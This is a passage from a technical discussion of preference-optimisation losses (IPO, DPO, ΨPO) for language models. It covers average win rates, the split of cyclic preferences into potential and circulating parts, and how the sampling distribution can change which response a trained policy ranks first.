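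This difference helps explain why *Preference learning made easy* (2025) classifies ΨPO, but not IPO, as a way of optimising a win rate. The two share an optimum, but the distinction matters when training stops before reaching it.

### Replacing win rates with single labels

L(π) still contains the unknown average win rates, whereas a dataset contains only individual judgements. Proposition 3 allows IPO to use these judgements directly. Let I(y, y′) be 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 if the rater prefers y′. The proposition states that

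average of (h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/β)²

differs from L(π) only by a constant that does not depend on the policy. Minimising one therefore minimises the other.

The replacement gives an equality only after averaging over all pairs. For a particular pair, the label averages to p(y ≻ y′), which is generally not the difference between the two average win rates. In the table, y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99, but their average win rates differ by only 0.12.

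Let f(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and w(y) = p(y ≻ μ), so that h(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′). Expanding either square gives h², a product of h with the target, and a term that does not involve π. The h² terms are identical, so it is enough to show that h times the label has the same average as h times the difference in win rates.

Take the label first. The average of h · I is the average of f(y) · I minus the average of f(y′) · I. If we hold y fixed, its opponent is an independent draw from μ, so the label averages to w(y). If we hold y′ fixed instead, the label is 1 whenever y′ loses, so it averages to 1 − w(y′). Since y and y′ have the same distribution, the result is

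average of f(y)w(y) − average of f(y)(1 − w(y)) = average of f(y)(2w(y) − 1).

For the difference in win rates, the product [f(y) − f(y′)] · [w(y) − w(y′)] expands into four terms. Two, f(y)w(y) and f(y′)w(y′), have the same average. The other two, f(y)w(y′) and f(y′)w(y), have a minus sign, and because y and y′ are independent, each product averages to the average of f times the average of w. The average of w is one half, since two independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win. The total is again the average of f(y)(2w(y) − 1), which completes the proof.

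The proof relies on y and y′ being independent draws from μ, and on h being a term for y minus the same term for y′. It also uses the convention that p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) sum to one. It does not need transitivity, which restricts how preferences among three responses fit together.

The choice of Ψ matters. A label is an unbiased estimate of p(y ≻ y′), so averaging labels gives the average win rate. Log-odds can't be estimated this way from a single judgement, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. Applying any finite Ψ to a 0/1 label gives Ψ(0) or Ψ(1), and the average of these is a straight-line function of p, which is equivalent to using the identity apart from a change of scale.

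### The loss that developers minimise

Each judgement can enter the loss twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Azar and colleagues include both versions, which reduces the variance of the estimate. Since swapping the responses only changes the sign of h, the average of the two terms is

½ (h − 1/β)² + ½ h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²),

where h now stands for h(y_w, y_l). The last term is a constant, so the loss for one comparison is

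(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))².

Multiplying the IPO loss by β², which does not move the minimum, gives (r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − ½)². For every observed comparison, IPO therefore fits the winner's lead in implicit reward to a target of one half, whatever the size of the majority. The majority affects the fitted gap through the number of raters who vote each way. If a share p prefers y to y′ and the model fits only this pair, the fitted gap is the weighted average of the targets +½ and −½, which is p − ½.

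Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive IPO's optimum directly from this final loss. Their method shows how the balance between many pairs produces an average win rate. With independent draws, the pair y, y′ has weight μ(y)μ(y′) in the data. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r̂(y) to zero gives

μ(y) Σ μ(y′) [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)] = μ(y) Σ μ(y′) [p(y ≻ y′) − ½].

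If μ(y) is positive, we can divide by it. The left side is then the amount by which y's implicit reward exceeds the average under μ, and the right side is p(y ≻ μ) − ½. Every implicit reward is therefore the response's average win rate plus the same constant. These averages are comparable because the remaining weights μ(y′) are the same for every y, so each response is compared with the same mix of responses. Like Azar and colleagues, Chen and colleagues place no restriction on the preference matrix.

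Independent sampling sometimes draws the same response twice, and datasets usually leave such pairs out. Hu and colleagues note that omitting them does not change the optimum. The gap h between a response and itself is always zero, so these pairs add only a constant to the loss.

Hu and colleagues also warn that the link to RLHF depends on the exact form of the loss. Blending the loss's target with other terms, for instance to keep the trade-off parameter between 0 and 1, would break that link. They reject such changes even though the target, 1/(2β), can become very large (it is 50 at β = 0.01), which may destabilise training.

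### Two responses and a certain preference

Suppose there are only two responses, every rater prefers y to y′, and both μ and the reference policy are uniform. Half of y's opponents are copies of itself, against which it scores one half, and it always beats the other half, so its average win rate is ¾. The average win rate of y′ is ¼. The difference is ½, so IPO's best policy has

π(y) = σ(0.5/β).

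This probability is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.62 at β = 1. It approaches 1 as β shrinks and the reference value of one half as β grows. DPO moves towards π(y) = 1 for every β because its loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Hu and colleagues prove a more general version of this contrast. An average win rate lies between zero and one, so changing β moves IPO's optimum between the reference policy and a policy that always gives the top response, even when some preferences are certain. Their corresponding result for DPO requires every preference probability to be strictly between zero and one.

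The same β also regularises more strongly under IPO than under DPO. If 75 per cent of raters prefer y, the implicit reward gap is 0.25 under IPO and 1.10 under DPO. For preferences close to even, the IPO gap is about a quarter of the DPO gap, because the logistic function has a slope of one quarter at zero. In that range, IPO gives roughly the same policy as DPO with a β four times as large. Comparisons at equal β therefore differ in the amount of regularisation as well as in the loss.

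Because the gap is bounded, a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the losing response a higher probability than the winner, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows. This happens when the reference policy favours the loser by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, which is 5 at β = 0.1. The reference log-ratios that Yang and colleagues measured vary far more than that, so many pairs could exceed the threshold. Reversing the log-ratio of −47 from the earlier DPO example would require β below about 0.011. Whether keeping the reference policy's ranking is a defect depends on how much one trusts that policy, since a large β is supposed to keep the trained policy close to it.

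### What the average win rate measures

Under Bradley–Terry, a response's reward is a property of the response alone, up to an arbitrary constant, and the same value predicts its chances against any opponent. An average win rate also depends on the opponents, even when Bradley–Terry describes the raters perfectly.

Suppose responses A, B and C have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −5. A beats B with probability 0.73, and both almost always beat C. If μ gives A and B probabilities of 0.45 each and C 0.1, the average win rates of A and B differ by 0.208. If μ gives A and B 0.05 each and C 0.9, the difference falls to 0.027 because most comparisons are now against C. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO makes A eight times as likely as B in the first case but only 1.3 times as likely in the second. DPO's exact optimum is the same in both cases because the rewards don't change. If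 Bradley–Terry fails, changing μ can reverse the order of two responses under IPO.

This gives IPO an objective with a clear meaning for any preference matrix. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) describes the optimum as a policy that raters prefer over μ, regularised towards π_ref. If μ and π_ref are the same, the optimum never does worse than μ. In that case μ beats itself half the time and has no KL penalty, so it scores ½ on the objective. The optimum must score at least ½ after its KL penalty is subtracted, so its win rate against μ is also at least ½. That win rate is strictly higher than ½ unless every response has the same average win rate against μ. If π_ref is much worse than μ, a large β can keep the optimum so close to π_ref that it loses to μ.

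Neither result guarantees that the policy does well against opponents other than μ. A policy can beat μ on average and still lose to a particular response almost every time. Training also keeps μ fixed however much the policy improves, except in online versions of IPO, which draw new responses from the current policy.

In practice, IPO can also fall well short of the optimum. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tested IPO on fixed data from a strong μ, a policy that had already had 4,000 steps of online IPO training. In theory, the win rate against μ should rise as a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its reference. In the experiments, performance barely improved as the KL divergence grew. This result does not contradict the derivation, which describes the exact minimiser when μ covers every possible response, but it shows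 that the derivation may be a poor guide to how a network trained on a finite dataset behaves.

### When the sampling assumptions fail

Sampling both responses independently from the same model, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, satisfies the first condition of Proposition 3. So does drawing several responses independently, ranking them and using every pair. Pairs from the same ranking are correlated, which makes the estimate noisier, but each pair still consists of two independent draws, so the expected loss stays the same.

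Other common-sense ways of choosing pairs violate the condition, such as keeping only the best and worst response from each ranking, or always comparing a response from one model with a response from another. In the second case, responses are never compared with others from the same model, so the set of opponents depends on which model produced the response. The loss still has a minimum, and the policy there still defines a scalar, but that scalar is generally no longer the average win rate against any single μ.

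In the transitive matrix with 0.60 for every pair, for example, a uniform μ gives A, B and C average win rates of 0.567, 0.5 and 0.433, so IPO puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C by 0.067 each. If raters compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, IPO can fit both pairs exactly, and both gaps become 0.1. No μ that gives all three responses some probability produces these gaps, because the average win rates of A and B differ by 0.1 times the combined probability of A and B, which is then less than 1.

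Theorem 2 fails for a different reason when μ gives zero probability to some responses that π_ref can produce. Azar and colleagues illustrate this with three responses. The reference policy is uniform, while μ gives y1 and y2 probability one half each and y3 probability zero. The loss then depends only on the ratio of π(y1) to π(y2), so every policy with the right ratio minimises it.

Suppose raters always prefer y1 to y2 and β is 1, so the right ratio of y1's probability to y2's is exp(0.5), or 1.65. A policy can have this ratio whether it leaves y3 at one third or gives y3 a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 between y1 and y2. The original objective has a single best policy, but it depends on how often y3 would beat y1 and y2. The best probability for y3 would be 0.23 if it always lost and 0.44 if it always won. The data can't distinguish these cases because they contain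 no comparisons with y3.

The objective contains a KL penalty that would rule out most of these policies, but the loss has no separate penalty and, like DPO's, constrains only the gaps between responses in the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also notes that IPO keeps the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l) near its reference value without keeping π(y) itself near π_ref(y). *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example of a policy that minimises the IPO loss but has unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy, because it moves probability to a response outside the data.

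Sampling the responses from π_ref makes μ equal to π_ref, which satisfies the support condition in principle. But a finite dataset omits nearly all the responses a language model could produce, so the loss alone does not determine the probabilities of the missing responses.

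## What the two losses fit when preferences form a cycle

A policy's implicit rewards give each response one number, and no such numbers can reproduce a majority cycle, so DPO and IPO have to discard part of cyclic preferences. Jiang and colleagues show how to split a set of pairwise preferences into a part that one number per response can match and a part that it can't. IPO's loss makes exactly this split, and DPO's loss makes a close logistic equivalent of it.

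### Potential and circulating parts

The decomposition starts from a graph whose nodes are responses to the same prompt, with an edge between two responses if raters have compared them. Each edge has a weight w(y, y′), the pair's share of all comparisons, and a score X(y, y′) for how strongly raters prefer y to y′. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the score. Jiang and colleagues allow several kinds of score, including the log-odds and the share of raters who prefer y minus the share who prefer y′. Half of that difference is p(y ≻ y′) − ½, the score that matters for IPO.

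Any set of scores splits in exactly one way into three parts:

X(y, y′) = [s(y) − s(y′)] + T(y, y′) + H(y, y′).

The bracket is the potential part, which comes from one number s(y) per response. T circulates around triangles, which are sets of three responses where raters have compared every pair. We can build T by sending a flow of some size around each triangle, adding up the flows along each edge and dividing by the edge's weight. H circulates around longer loops, and its sum around every triangle is zero. Jiang and colleagues call the three parts the gradient, curl and harmonic flows.

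T and H together make up the circulating part, R = T + H. It satisfies

Σ w(y, y′) R(y, y′) = 0 for every response y,

where the sum runs over the responses y′ that raters have compared with y. In other words, a response's leads over some opponents exactly cancel its deficits against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same condition, with a uniform average over opponents, to define the cyclic part of a preference function.

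To find the potential part, we choose s to minimise

Σ w(y, y′) [X(y, y′) − (s(y) − s(y′))]²,

and the circulating part is whatever remains. Setting the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero gives the condition above. It also follows that the weighted sum of squared scores is the sum for the potential part plus the sum for the circulating part, so we can state what share of the scores circulates. If raters have compared all 45 pairs of ten responses, the potential part has nine independent values and the circulating part has 36.

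H can be non-zero only when raters have not compared every pair. Suppose they compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and 60 per cent prefer the first response each time. With p − ½ as the score, each edge scores 0.1 in the same direction around the loop. There are no triangles, so this cyclic flow belongs entirely to H. If raters also compare A with C, the loop splits into two triangles and H must be zero, whatever the result of the new comparison.

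Jiang and colleagues suggest that when T is large and H is small, the ranking is unreliable for neighbouring options but reliable for options that are far apart. For example, diners' combined preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first. This interpretation can be useful for sparse data, but it doesn't always hold. When raters have compared every pair, H is always zero, even if the cycle includes responses whose fitted numbers are far apart.

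A circulating part can also appear without a majority cycle. In the transitive matrix with 0.60 for every pair, p − ½ is 0.1 for A over B, B over C and A over C. With equal weights, the potential part gives gaps of 0.067, 0.067 and 0.133, which leaves 0.033 circulating from A to B to C and back to A. A majority cycle, however, always leaves a circulating part, because every score around the loop is positive and so the total can't be zero. This holds for both p − ½ and the log-odds.

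### IPO as weighted least squares

The average win rate describes IPO's optimum when both responses are independent draws from μ. For any other choice of pairs, we can expand the square in the loss. Write d for the gap r̂(y) − r̂(y′) and p for p(y ≻ y′). After multiplication by β², each rater who prefers y contributes (d − ½)² and each rater who prefers y′ contributes (d + ½)². The average for the pair is

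p(d − ½)² + (1 − p)(d + ½)² = d² − 2(p − ½)d + ¼ = [d − (p − ½)]² + p(1 − p).

Adding up all pairs gives

Σ w(y, y′) [r̂(y) − r̂(y′) − (p(y ≻ y′) − ½)]² + Σ w(y, y′) p(y ≻ y′) p(y′ ≻ y).

The second sum reflects disagreement among raters and doesn't depend on the policy. The first sum is the least-squares problem of Jiang and colleagues with p − ½ as the score. So IPO's implicit reward is the potential part of p − ½, up to a constant, for any pair weights. The log-ratio gap h = d/β has a target of (p − ½)/β for each pair.

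At the minimum, every response y satisfies

Σ w(y, y′) [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)] = Σ w(y, y′) [p(y ≻ y′) − ½].

If raters compare every pair equally often, IPO scores each response by its average win rate. Jiang and colleagues' method likewise recovers the Borda count in that case. If the compared pairs form no loops, the preferences can't be inconsistent around one, so IPO fits every pair exactly.

### DPO as the logistic counterpart

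For a single pair, the derivative of DPO's average loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, which is why the gap settles where σ(d) equals p. Since r̂(y) appears in every comparison that involves y, the derivative of the whole loss with respect to r̂(y) is zero when

Σ w(y, y′) σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = Σ w(y, y′) p(y ≻ y′).

The left side is the fitted model's predicted share of comparisons that y wins, and the right side is the actual share. DPO makes the two shares equal for every response, but its prediction may not match the actual win rate for a particular pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives the same condition for Bradley–Terry reward models.

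The condition means that DPO's misfit, p(y ≻ y′) − σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)), also has a weighted sum of zero at every response. Both methods therefore leave a circulating error in the probabilities. To turn a reward gap into a probability, IPO adds ½ to the gap, while DPO applies the logistic function. When preferences are nearly even, the two methods' rewards differ essentially only in scale, with DPO's about four times as large. Xing proves that when all log-odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit is the potential part of the log-odds, up to an error that shrinks as the cube of their size.

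For stronger preferences, one method can fit exactly while the other leaves a residual. If A, B and C have Bradley–Terry rewards of 4, 2 and 0, raters prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.881, and A to C with probability 0.982. DPO fits these probabilities exactly. IPO with equal weights leaves a cyclic residual of 0.093 on every edge, even though the raters follow a single reward. If the probabilities for the same pairs are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, IPO fits them exactly but DPO does not, because they violate Bradley–Terry.

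Azar and colleagues report that, on their four-response matrix, DPO at β = 0.1 favours y1, whereas IPO favours y4. They attribute this to y1's 0.99 chance of beating y2. But if each pair is equally common, the condition on wins means that DPO's exact optimum can't favour y1. Fitted wins rise with reward, so the response with the most wins must have the highest reward. Against the other three responses, y4 has 2.25 expected wins and y1 has 1.49. Solving for the rewards puts y4's 0.85 above y1's. Unequal pair frequencies, a small sample of labels or an unfinished training run could each explain the reported result.

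### A symmetric cycle

In the three-rater cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of two thirds. If each pair is equally common, every response has an average win rate of one half, so IPO gives all three the same implicit reward. DPO does too, because each response wins one of its two match-ups on average, as equal rewards predict. Both methods therefore leave the policy at π_ref for any β.

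The policy and the loss are then the same as if every rater had flipped a coin. DPO's loss starts at log 2, or 0.693 per comparison, and no policy can lower this average. A model free to give each pair its own probability could reach 0.637. DPO's loss is 0.057 higher because it uses one number per response. For IPO, the loss multiplied by β² stays at 0.25, of which 0.222 comes from disagreement among raters and 0.028 from the cycle.

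This floor applies to any scalar reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, and two papers estimate it for more general preferences. Xing shows that, for small log-odds, the unavoidable excess loss is about one eighth of the mean square of the circulating part of the log-odds. In the symmetric cycle, that part is log 2 on every edge, so the estimate is 0.060, close to the true value of 0.057.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove a lower bound on the excess loss that holds even when the log-odds aren't small. They take three random responses, square the loop total of their log-odds, and multiply the result by the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. The excess loss is at least one eighteenth of the average of this product. For the symmetric cycle, the bound is 0.018 per comparison between different responses, about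 a third of the true excess. They state that a similar bound holds for DPO.

The bound applies only to rewards that predict, for each pair, a majority no larger than the actual one. The best-fitting reward can violate this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, because matching a response's total wins may require predicting too large a majority for one pair.

Their paper also argues that a reward model with a richer internal representation of responses can fit preferences worse, because it distinguishes more responses and so exposes more cycles. In their own example, the symmetric cycle, the total excess loss is 0.057 whether the representation is coarse or fine. A coarse representation that merges A and C hides the cycle, so B appears to win half its comparisons against the merged response, and the best reward is constant. A finer representation exposes the cycle, but the best reward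 is still constant. Only the classification of the loss changes, from lost information to disagreement that no scalar reward can fit.

More generally, if a finer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one made, it still allows every reward the coarser one allowed. With an unrestricted reward function, the lowest possible loss therefore can't rise. In their experiments, total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate representation size, but the higher loss at larger sizes must have another cause, such as limits on the reward function or imperfect fitting.

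A cycle can also change what DPO does with one-sided labels. Azar and colleagues note that labelling each pair of three responses once gives either an order or a cycle. Their experiment uses the order, and DPO moves towards always giving the top response. In the cycle, each response wins once and loses once, so DPO stays at π_ref even though each pair's only label is one-sided. Whether DPO has a finite fit therefore depends on how the labels connect the responses.

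### An uneven cycle

In the symmetric case, everything circulates. Now suppose that 90 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer C to A, and that μ and the reference policy are both uniform. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B. For IPO, the scores split as follows:

| Pair | p − ½ | Potential part | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
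| A over B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| C over A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The fitted gap for each pair is its score minus the circulating part. If the circulating part is larger than the score, the fit reverses that pair's majority. This happens for B over C and for C over A, so IPO ranks A first, then C, then B, and contradicts two of the three majorities. Every ranking must contradict at least one majority in a cycle, but ranking C first, then A, then B would contradict only one. IPO puts A first and B last because the large majority for A over B adds 0.4 to A's total and subtracts 0.4 from B's.

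DPO has to match the same totals. Against its two opponents, A expects 1.3 wins, C expects 1 and B expects 0.7. By symmetry, the rewards have the form a, 0 and −a for A, C and B, so A's total requires

σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.3,

which gives a = 0.417. The fitted probabilities are 0.697 for A over B, 0.603 for A over C and 0.603 for C over B. Compared with the actual probabilities, 0.203 circulates on every edge, almost the same amount as under IPO. The fitted majority of 0.603 for A over C is slightly larger than the actual majority of 0.6, which runs the other way, so this optimum just violates the condition of Dong and colleagues.

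Using the log-odds as Ψ in the general objective of Azar and colleagues gives a third set of rewards. The log-odds are 2.197 for A over B and 0.405 for each of the other two majorities, so A's average is (0 + 2.197 − 0.405)/3 = 0.597, B's is −0.597 and C's is zero. With uniform μ, these averages are the potential part of the log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry, this objective would have the same best policy as DPO, but here its rewards for A and B differ from DPO's by more than 40 per cent.

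The table gives the three sets of rewards, with a constant subtracted so that C's reward is zero, and the best policies at β = 0.1.

| Method | Reward of A | Reward of C | Reward of B | π(A) | π(C) | π(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| DPO | 0.417 | 0 | −0.417 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| ΨPO with log-odds | 0.597 | 0 | −0.597 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |

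All three put the responses in the same order, and IPO and DPO differ mostly in scale. At β = 0.4, DPO gives A, C and B probabilities of 0.677, 0.239 and 0.084, close to those of IPO at β = 0.1. But at equal β, DPO gives A nearly all the probability, although 60 per cent of raters prefer C to A.

DPO's average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.652 during training, while a model with a separate probability for each pair could reach 0.557. DPO's improvement comes entirely from comparisons of A with B, where the loss falls to 0.444. On the other two pairs the loss rises to 0.756, so the trained policy predicts raters' choices there worse than a coin flip would.

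The preferences alone determine the total misfit around the loop, and the pair weights determine how it is spread across the edges. For IPO the total is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. Because w(y, y′) R(y, y′) must be the same on all three edges, most of the misfit falls on rarely compared pairs. Suppose 80 per cent of comparisons are between B and C, and each of the other pairs gets 10 per cent. The circulating part is then 0.035 for B over C and 0.282 on each of the other two edges. IPO now ranks B above C, as the majority does, and the only majority it reverses is C over A.

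### Measuring what the policy leaves out

Nobody can tell from the trained policy alone that these raters had cyclic preferences. Suppose other raters have transitive preferences: 70 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C and 60 per cent prefer C to B. IPO's best policy is again 0.665 for A, 0.245 for C and 0.090 for B. DPO would likewise learn the same policy from the cyclic raters as from transitive raters whose probabilities for these pairs were 0.697, 0.603 and 0.603. Under both losses, the policy omits the circulating part of the preferences, and a larger network or more labels for the same pairs would not restore it.

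The comparison data still contain the circulating part, provided that several raters judged each pair and the pairs form loops. The residual for each pair is the observed share of votes for y minus the fitted probability, which is ½ + r̂(y) − r̂(y′) for IPO and σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) for DPO. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the least-squares residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Finding the total residual takes one least-squares fit, but separating triangles from longer loops can take far more computation.

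If training stopped early or the network couldn't represent the optimum, some of the residual is underfitting. At either method's exact optimum, the first-order conditions make the weighted residuals sum to zero at every response, so a non-zero sum shows that different rewards would fit the data better. For IPO, fitting the residuals by least squares and subtracting that fit removes the underfitting and leaves the circulating part.

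Sampling noise also creates circulation. Xing accounted for it in a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The circulating part made up 4.2 per cent of the weighted sum of squared log-odds, against 58 per cent in the uneven cycle. Xing then fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from it. Noise alone produced an average share of 2.5 per cent, and rarely one as high as the observed share (p = 0.008).

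The test is evidence that no single score per model generated these votes, but the best Bradley–Terry fit lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and some of that was noise. Counting ties as half-wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. Rejecting additivity also doesn't show that the preferences are intransitive, and no single triangle was significant after Xing corrected for the number he examined. The votes covered many prompts and voters, so combining them could have produced the circulation. The circulation is among models rather than alternative responses to one prompt.

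A clear residual doesn't explain why the preferences circulate. In Xing's theory, raters have a consistent underlying reward but notice some differences more easily than others, so the log-odds for each pair equal the reward difference multiplied by the attention it receives. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and uneven attention produces log-odds of 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The majority prefers the response with the higher true reward in every pair. But about 0.167 circulates on each edge, more than the 0.1 in favour of A over B, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

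In this case the raters have no cyclic taste for a better model to preserve, but discarding the circulating part still gives the wrong order. Attention alone can't produce a majority cycle, because it changes only the size of each log-odds, not its sign. Xing's model needs an additional bias to produce one, such as a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or looks more familiar.

Many preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt. A single pair can't form a cycle, so the residual can't reveal one, even if raters would have produced a cycle when shown a third response.

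## Which response comes out on top

In the uneven cycle, DPO and IPO learned different rewards but ranked the responses in the same order, with A first, C second and B last. The two methods always agree on the order if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ and the policy can take any form, because both then rank responses by average win rate, whether or not the preferences contain a cycle.

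### Why the two orders agree

For IPO, the implicit reward is the average win rate plus a constant, so the order follows immediately. For DPO, start from the condition that each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. With independent draws, the weight of a pair is μ(y)μ(y′). Dividing the condition by μ(y) gives

Σ μ(y′) σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = p(y ≻ μ).

Now define

F(t) = Σ μ(y′) σ(t − r̂(y′)),

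which is the predicted average win rate of a response with reward t. F is the same function for every response, and it rises strictly with t. Since F(r̂(y)) = p(y ≻ μ), one response has a higher implicit reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

The proof requires DPO's loss to have a finite minimum, which it does if every preference probability lies strictly between zero and one. The preferences among three responses don't have to be consistent with one another, so the proof also holds when they form a cycle. The responses are ordered by implicit reward, which is the same as ordering them by the policy's probabilities if the reference policy is uniform.

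Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the corresponding result for Bradley–Terry reward models. They assumed unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs and added a small penalty on squared rewards, which guarantees a minimum even when some preferences are certain. They were interested in "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to DPO and to any sampling distribution (Proposition 4.2), and noted that IPO's objective is the same quantity. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying condition on wins back to Zermelo, who assumed that Bradley–Terry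 holds.

If the pairs are not independent draws, the two orders can differ. Suppose raters compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D, and 95 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer C to B, and 75 per cent prefer D to C. The comparisons form no loop, so both methods fit every pair exactly. With B's reward set to zero, IPO gives A 0.45, C 0.25 and D 0.50, so it ranks D first. DPO ranks A first because it gives A 2.94, C 1.10 and D 2.20.

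*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes another effect of the choice of pairs. Suppose a dataset has two comparisons, one where y3 beats y2 and one where y2 beats y1. IPO gives each winner a lead of 1/2, so y3 leads y1 by 1. Adding a third comparison where y3 beats y1 supports this order but reduces y3's lead over y1 to 2/3, because IPO's target for every observed win is a lead of 1/2.

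### The reported disagreement on four responses

The shared ordering helps narrow down why Azar and colleagues reported that DPO favours y1 and IPO favours y4 on their four-response matrix. Under a uniform μ, both exact optima favour y4.

No other choice of μ would explain the disagreement either. The average win rate of y1 is higher than that of y4 only if y2 makes up more than 51 per cent of μ, and IPO would then rank y1 above y4 as well.

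Stopping DPO early is not enough to explain this result. With small gradient steps on the exact loss, starting from π_ref with a uniform μ, any two responses with equal implicit rewards also have equal predicted win rates, so the next step gives a higher reward to the one with the higher actual win rate. All rewards are equal at the start, so y4 moves ahead of y1, and y1 can never overtake it.

Azar and colleagues' explanation, that y1 is almost certain to beat y2, fits the log-odds version of ΨPO better than it fits DPO. Even the log-odds objective favours y4 under a uniform μ, because y4's average log-odds are 0.82 and y1's are 0.60. But if y2 has between 30 and 58 per cent of μ's probability and the other three responses share the rest equally, the log-odds objective ranks y1 above y4, while IPO ranks y4 higher. However, DPO need not follow the log-odds objective here, because the matrix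 violates Bradley–Terry.

A small sample of labels, noise in the optimiser or a deliberate choice of pairs could each have produced the reported result. The main text of the paper doesn't give the sampling distribution, the number of comparisons or the number of training steps for this example, and according to its checklist, the source code is not provided. For example, suppose half the comparisons are between y2 and y3, 21 per cent between y1 and y2, 21 per cent between y2 and y4, and 8 per cent between y1 and y3. IPO then puts y4 ahead of y1 by 0.005, and DPO puts y1 ahead of y4 by 0.05. The reported result is therefore possible, but the preference matrix and the two losses alone do not determine it.

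### The sampling distribution can choose the winner

If preferences form a cycle, changing μ can put any response in the cycle first. In the uneven cycle, 90 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer C to A. The table shows the average win rates under three sampling distributions, followed by IPO's best policy for a uniform reference and β = 0.1.

| μ(A), μ(B), μ(C) | Average win rates of A, B, C | π(A), π(B), π(C) | First |
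|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | A |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.46, 0.54, 0.50 | 0.212, 0.472, 0.316 | B |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53, 0.19, 0.57 | 0.396, 0.013, 0.591 | C |

The raters have the same preferences in every row. When most opponents are C, the average win rate is mostly the chance of beating C, which is highest for B. When most are A, C has the highest average. DPO's winner matches IPO's in each row because both methods rank responses by these averages. If μ gives A and B one sixth each and C two thirds, all three averages are one half, and both methods leave the policy at π_ref.

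DPO's first choice can also depend on μ when preferences are transitive. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater. The first type assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to responses y1, y2 and y3, and the second assigns 3, 9 and 4. Each type follows Bradley–Terry, but the combined population does not. If μ gives y1 and y2 equal probability, raising the probability of y3 from 0.02 to 0.04 changes DPO's first choice from y2 to y1. A majority prefers y2 to each of the other responses, but only 50.2 per cent prefer it to y1.

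The same paper looked for this sensitivity in survey data, using a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. It treated the four answers as options, estimated rewards for three political groups with a standard choice model, and calculated average win rates. Under uniform sampling, the third option had the highest average win rate, although each group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to other options changed the winner. Because the comparisons came from the fitted model, the result shows how sensitive the rule is for realistic disagreements, but not how often the problem occurs in real comparison data.

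Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's best policy is the same for every μ with full support if and only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. If they do, the true rewards satisfy the condition on wins for any μ. For the converse, if μ puts nearly all its probability on two responses, DPO's prediction for that pair approaches the actual preference probability. A policy that is optimal for every μ must therefore match the preference probability of every pair, which is possible only under Bradley–Terry. More labels make the estimate for a given μ more precise but do not remove the dependence on μ.

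### When the response that beats all others loses

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. There may not be one, because a cycle can make every response lose to at least one other. The Smith set, which always exists, is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the uneven cycle, the Smith set contains all three responses.

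Chen and colleagues ask whether IPO with a uniform reference meets three requirements. It should give a Condorcet winner the highest probability, give every member of the Smith set a higher probability than every outsider, and preserve the order of transitive preferences. Their Proposition 4 shows that no fixed μ guarantees any of these for all preference matrices. For any μ that gives three responses positive probability, they construct transitive preferences with

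p(A ≻ B) = p(A ≻ C) = ½ + μ(C)/4,

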